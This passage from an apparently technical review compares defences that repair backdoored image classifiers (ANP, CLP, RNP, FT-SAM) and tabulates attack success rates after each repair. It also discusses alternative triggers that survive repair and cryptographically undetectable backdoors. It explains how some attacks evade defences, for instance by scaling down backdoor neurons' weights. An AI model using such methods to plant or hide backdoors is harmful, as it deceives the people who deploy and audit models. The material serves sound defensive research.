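where f_k is the channel's output, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and the bars denote the length of the difference. TAC stands for trigger-activated change. Neural Cleanse's pruning rule compares the average activation with and without the trigger, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a neuron's activation rises by 3 on half the images and falls by 3 on the rest, that rule gives it a score of 0, whereas its TAC is 3.

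In backdoored networks, some channels had far higher trigger-activated change (TAC) than any channel in a clean network, even under attacks designed to hide in latent space. A defender doesn't have the trigger, so she can't compute TAC. The four methods below try to find or weaken these channels without the trigger.

ANP makes small changes to the neurons' weights, choosing those most likely to activate the backdoor, and prunes the neurons most sensitive to these changes. The idea is that a backdoored network already contains a route from almost any image to the target class, and that small changes to the right weights can open this route without a trigger.

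CLP uses no images at all. It calculates an upper bound on how much each channel's output can change for a given change in its input, known as a Lipschitz constant. For a single neuron with weights w, the bound follows from

|w · u − w · v| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖u − v‖

so it is simply the length of the weight vector. A trigger that covers few pixels has to cause a large change further on, which requires channels with high bounds. CLP prunes the channels whose bounds are unusually high for their layer. Suppose that eight channels have bounds of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The mean is about 1.4 and the standard deviation about 1.0, so a limit of two standard deviations above the mean would remove only the last channel.

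Tan and Shokri's targeted variant might evade this rule. If the network scales down the backdoor neurons by shrinking their incoming weights, their bounds shrink by the same factor, and CLP would rank them last for pruning. The large weights that compensate are in C, whose outputs the defender can't prune because each one belongs to a class.

RNP makes the network unlearn the ordinary task on a set of clean images and then lets it recover. The recovery should rely on neurons that the ordinary task needs and leave the backdoor neurons inactive, so the defender can identify and prune them. This assumes the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. If adversarial embedding makes the trigger activate the neurons for "bird", the recovery needs those neurons too, and RNP identifies fewer backdoor neurons to prune.

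FT-SAM doesn't prune. It builds on the observation that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights, and fine-tunes with a method called sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w that minimise

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e)

Here L is the loss on clean images, e is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises L(w) alone, so it tends to have little effect on neurons that clean images don't activate. Adding e may activate such a neuron and raise the loss, which training can then reduce by weakening the neuron. Of the four methods, FT-SAM seems the best suited to a backdoor that shares neurons with the ordinary task, because it doesn't require separating the backdoor's neurons from the task's.

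### Twelve attacks against nine repairs

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, nine of which repair the weights. They used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 5% of the training set by default. The defender had 5% of the training data for Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF(U), none for CLP, and 1%, or 500 images, for the others.

The table gives the attack success rate in percent after each repair. In DFST and SSDT, the attacker controls training, and SSDT works only on images from chosen source classes. Qi and colleagues' Adap-Blend attack changes only the training data.

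| Repair | BadNets | DFST | SSDT | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 95.5 |
| ANP | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 67.7 |
| CLP | 49.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| RNP | 13.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 98.7 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.4 |
| I-BAU | 76.0 | 19.1 | 3.1 | 37.3 |
| FST | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
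| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.1 | 22.3 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

I-BAU searches for pixel changes that mislead the model and fine-tunes the model to resist them. FST pushes the model away from its backdoored state during fine-tuning. BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its success rate falls below 60%. By that measure, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine repairs. SSDT failed against all nine, and DFST survived only Fine-Pruning. Adap-Blend survived Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and plain fine-tuning, but failed against the other five.

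The 60% limit is generous to the defender. After FT-SAM, Adap-Blend still worked on more than a fifth of triggered images, which could be enough for an attacker who can try several times. Some repairs also damaged the model. RNP almost eliminated Adap-Blend's backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%. RNP also lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy by nine points, so the drop doesn't confirm that Adap-Blend's backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task.

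On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM was the only repair that brought all 12 attacks below the limit. The highest remaining success rate was 24%, and clean accuracy fell by at most three points. FT-SAM did much worse on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, where Xu, Liu and colleagues tried three repairs. The AdvDoor attack survived all three, with a success rate of 98.9% after FT-SAM, and the SSDT attack survived two. The finding that every attack fails against at least one defence therefore holds for CIFAR-10 but not for images in general.

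Tan and Shokri's attack was not among the 12, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. DFST and SSDT make the closest assumptions, since their attackers also train the model, and plain fine-tuning on 500 images removed both. Hiding a backdoor in latent space evidently doesn't make it robust to changes in the weights. But neither attack included 1,000 epochs of training against a discriminator, and the results don't establish how much that would help.

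The table's results for Adap-Blend come from a stronger and probably less hidden version of the attack than the one in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. That experiment altered 300 images, whereas 5% of CIFAR-10 is 2,500, and they found that the attack is poorly hidden when it uses many more than 300. Its success rate before any repair was also much higher here, at 99.7% compared with 76.5%.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also designed their own attack with weight-based defences in mind, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed above the 60% limit against all nine repairs.

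### When the known trigger stops working

All these success rates are for the trigger the attacker planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that a repair can make this trigger harmless while other patterns still activate the same backdoor.

A trigger that survives image compression must also work in many slightly altered versions. The more interesting claim is that patterns that look quite different from the trigger also activate the backdoor, because the network maps many different images to nearby representations.

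Abad and colleagues first computed the average shift in latent space from clean images to triggered ones, much as FIRE does with a known trigger. They then searched for small pixel changes that move an image towards the target class and along that shift. The search produces a different pattern for each image.

Abad and colleagues tested three repairs on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%, but alternative trigger patterns still worked on 74–87% of images. NAD fine-tunes the model to imitate a clean network's attention patterns. It reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7–10%, but the alternatives still reached 63–85%. The third repair trained the model on correctly labelled images containing the original trigger. This also stopped that trigger in most cases but often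 left the alternatives effective, including some generated before the repair.

It is less clear that these patterns use the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can push even a network with no backdoor towards almost any class. The search could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the limit in *TrojanZoo*'s adversarial retraining. The success rate of the same search on clean networks would settle the matter, but in their main comparison, Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which did no better than chance.

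They added the latent shift to the search to rule out ordinary weaknesses, but it wasn't needed for success. In their own tests, a standard search that aims for the target class and ignores the shift did at least as well in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 with the same limit on pixel changes. A high success rate therefore isn't enough to tell whether a backdoor survived or the network is just easy to fool.

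Their experiment in latent space is better evidence that the shift matters. They moved the representations of 100 clean images along this shift without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the end. However, moving representations from the average image towards the average bird would probably have a similar effect in a clean network.

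Trigger reconstruction supports the general claim more strongly, because Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that works on nearly all images, and clean networks normally have none. In *TrojanZoo*, the masks it found for models backdoored with adversarial embedding averaged 5.8 in size, while the true trigger covered nine pixels. The masks' overlap with the trigger was 0.42, where 1 means that both cover the same pixels. Pang and colleagues conclude that an attack plants a distribution of triggers, even if the attacker intended only one.

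Abad and colleagues recommend that defences erase the region of latent space that the backdoor uses. If adversarial embedding has placed the triggered trucks among real birds, that region is the bird region, and the shift from clean to triggered images is the direction towards birds. A defender can't remove either without harming the ordinary task, but she can remove the link in H between the white square and the bird region. Fine-Pruning probably broke this link in Pang and colleagues' test.

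Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but using a pattern computed for one image requires access to the model, or to a similar one, and control over the exact pixels. A repair that defeats only the sticker still removes most of the backdoor's usefulness to an attacker who tampers with physical signs, but less of its usefulness to one who can submit digital images.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

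A defender who repairs only the models that look suspicious has to be able to recognise a backdoored one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that for some models this may be impossible. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T gives nearly the same results on clean and backdoored models:

|Pr(T(clean model) = 1) − Pr(T(backdoored model) = 1)| ≈ 0

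"Efficient" means the test finishes in a reasonable time as the model grows. An exhaustive search might find the backdoor, but it would take too long to be useful.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of undetectability in that work. In one construction, the model checks whether an input carries a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. A defender who can only query the model has no realistic chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. If she can read the weights, however, she can find the part that checks signatures.

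The stronger kind holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data. It applies to restricted training procedures, such as one for a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, with extra variance along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates.

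To find that direction, the defender has to look for unusual variance, as the spectral filter does. But here the extra variance is too small to stand out from random variation, so finding the most variable direction doesn't help. The defender would have to check the possible groups of coordinates one by one. With 1,000 coordinates, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Cryptographers and statisticians believe that no efficient shortcut exists, and the proof depends on their being right.

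Tan and Shokri's adversarial embedding and the method of Goldwasser and colleagues hide different things, and a model could have either property without the other. Adversarial embedding hides triggered activations among clean ones, which helps keep a defender who has the poisoned samples from identifying them. It doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor's existence, as the Neural Cleanse scores in *TrojanZoo* show. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor's existence from a defender who has the model but no triggered input. Once the defender obtains a triggered input, their guarantee no longer applies, and that input's activations may look unusual.

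The proof also requires knowing the exact distribution of clean weights. This is known when an honest developer draws them from a standard bell curve, but nobody has a formula for the distribution that ordinary training produces. In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues claimed to come close to the same property in two modern image classifiers, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer, by exploiting directions that the networks had already learned. They conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can tell the result from a clean model. The conjecture covers only the planted weights, not the trigger in the image, and assumes the defender can't train clean models for comparison.

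According to Eggen and colleagues, a preprint by Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, offers a proof of undetectability for pretrained classifiers, but its "clean" model has random noise added to the weights. A buyer who expects ordinary trained weights might find the noise suspicious.

A defender may be able to remove an undetectable backdoor, since she can repair every model she receives without testing it first. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees that some backdoors persist through later changes, and Eggen and colleagues report that none of the defences they tried, including Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, neutralised their backdoors without making the model unusable. But in several of Eggen and colleagues' tests, the triggers also fooled clean networks most of the time, so the planted weights added little. They did not test ANP, CLP,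 RNP or FT-SAM. FT-SAM would be the most useful to try, since it can weaken a backdoor without recognising it.
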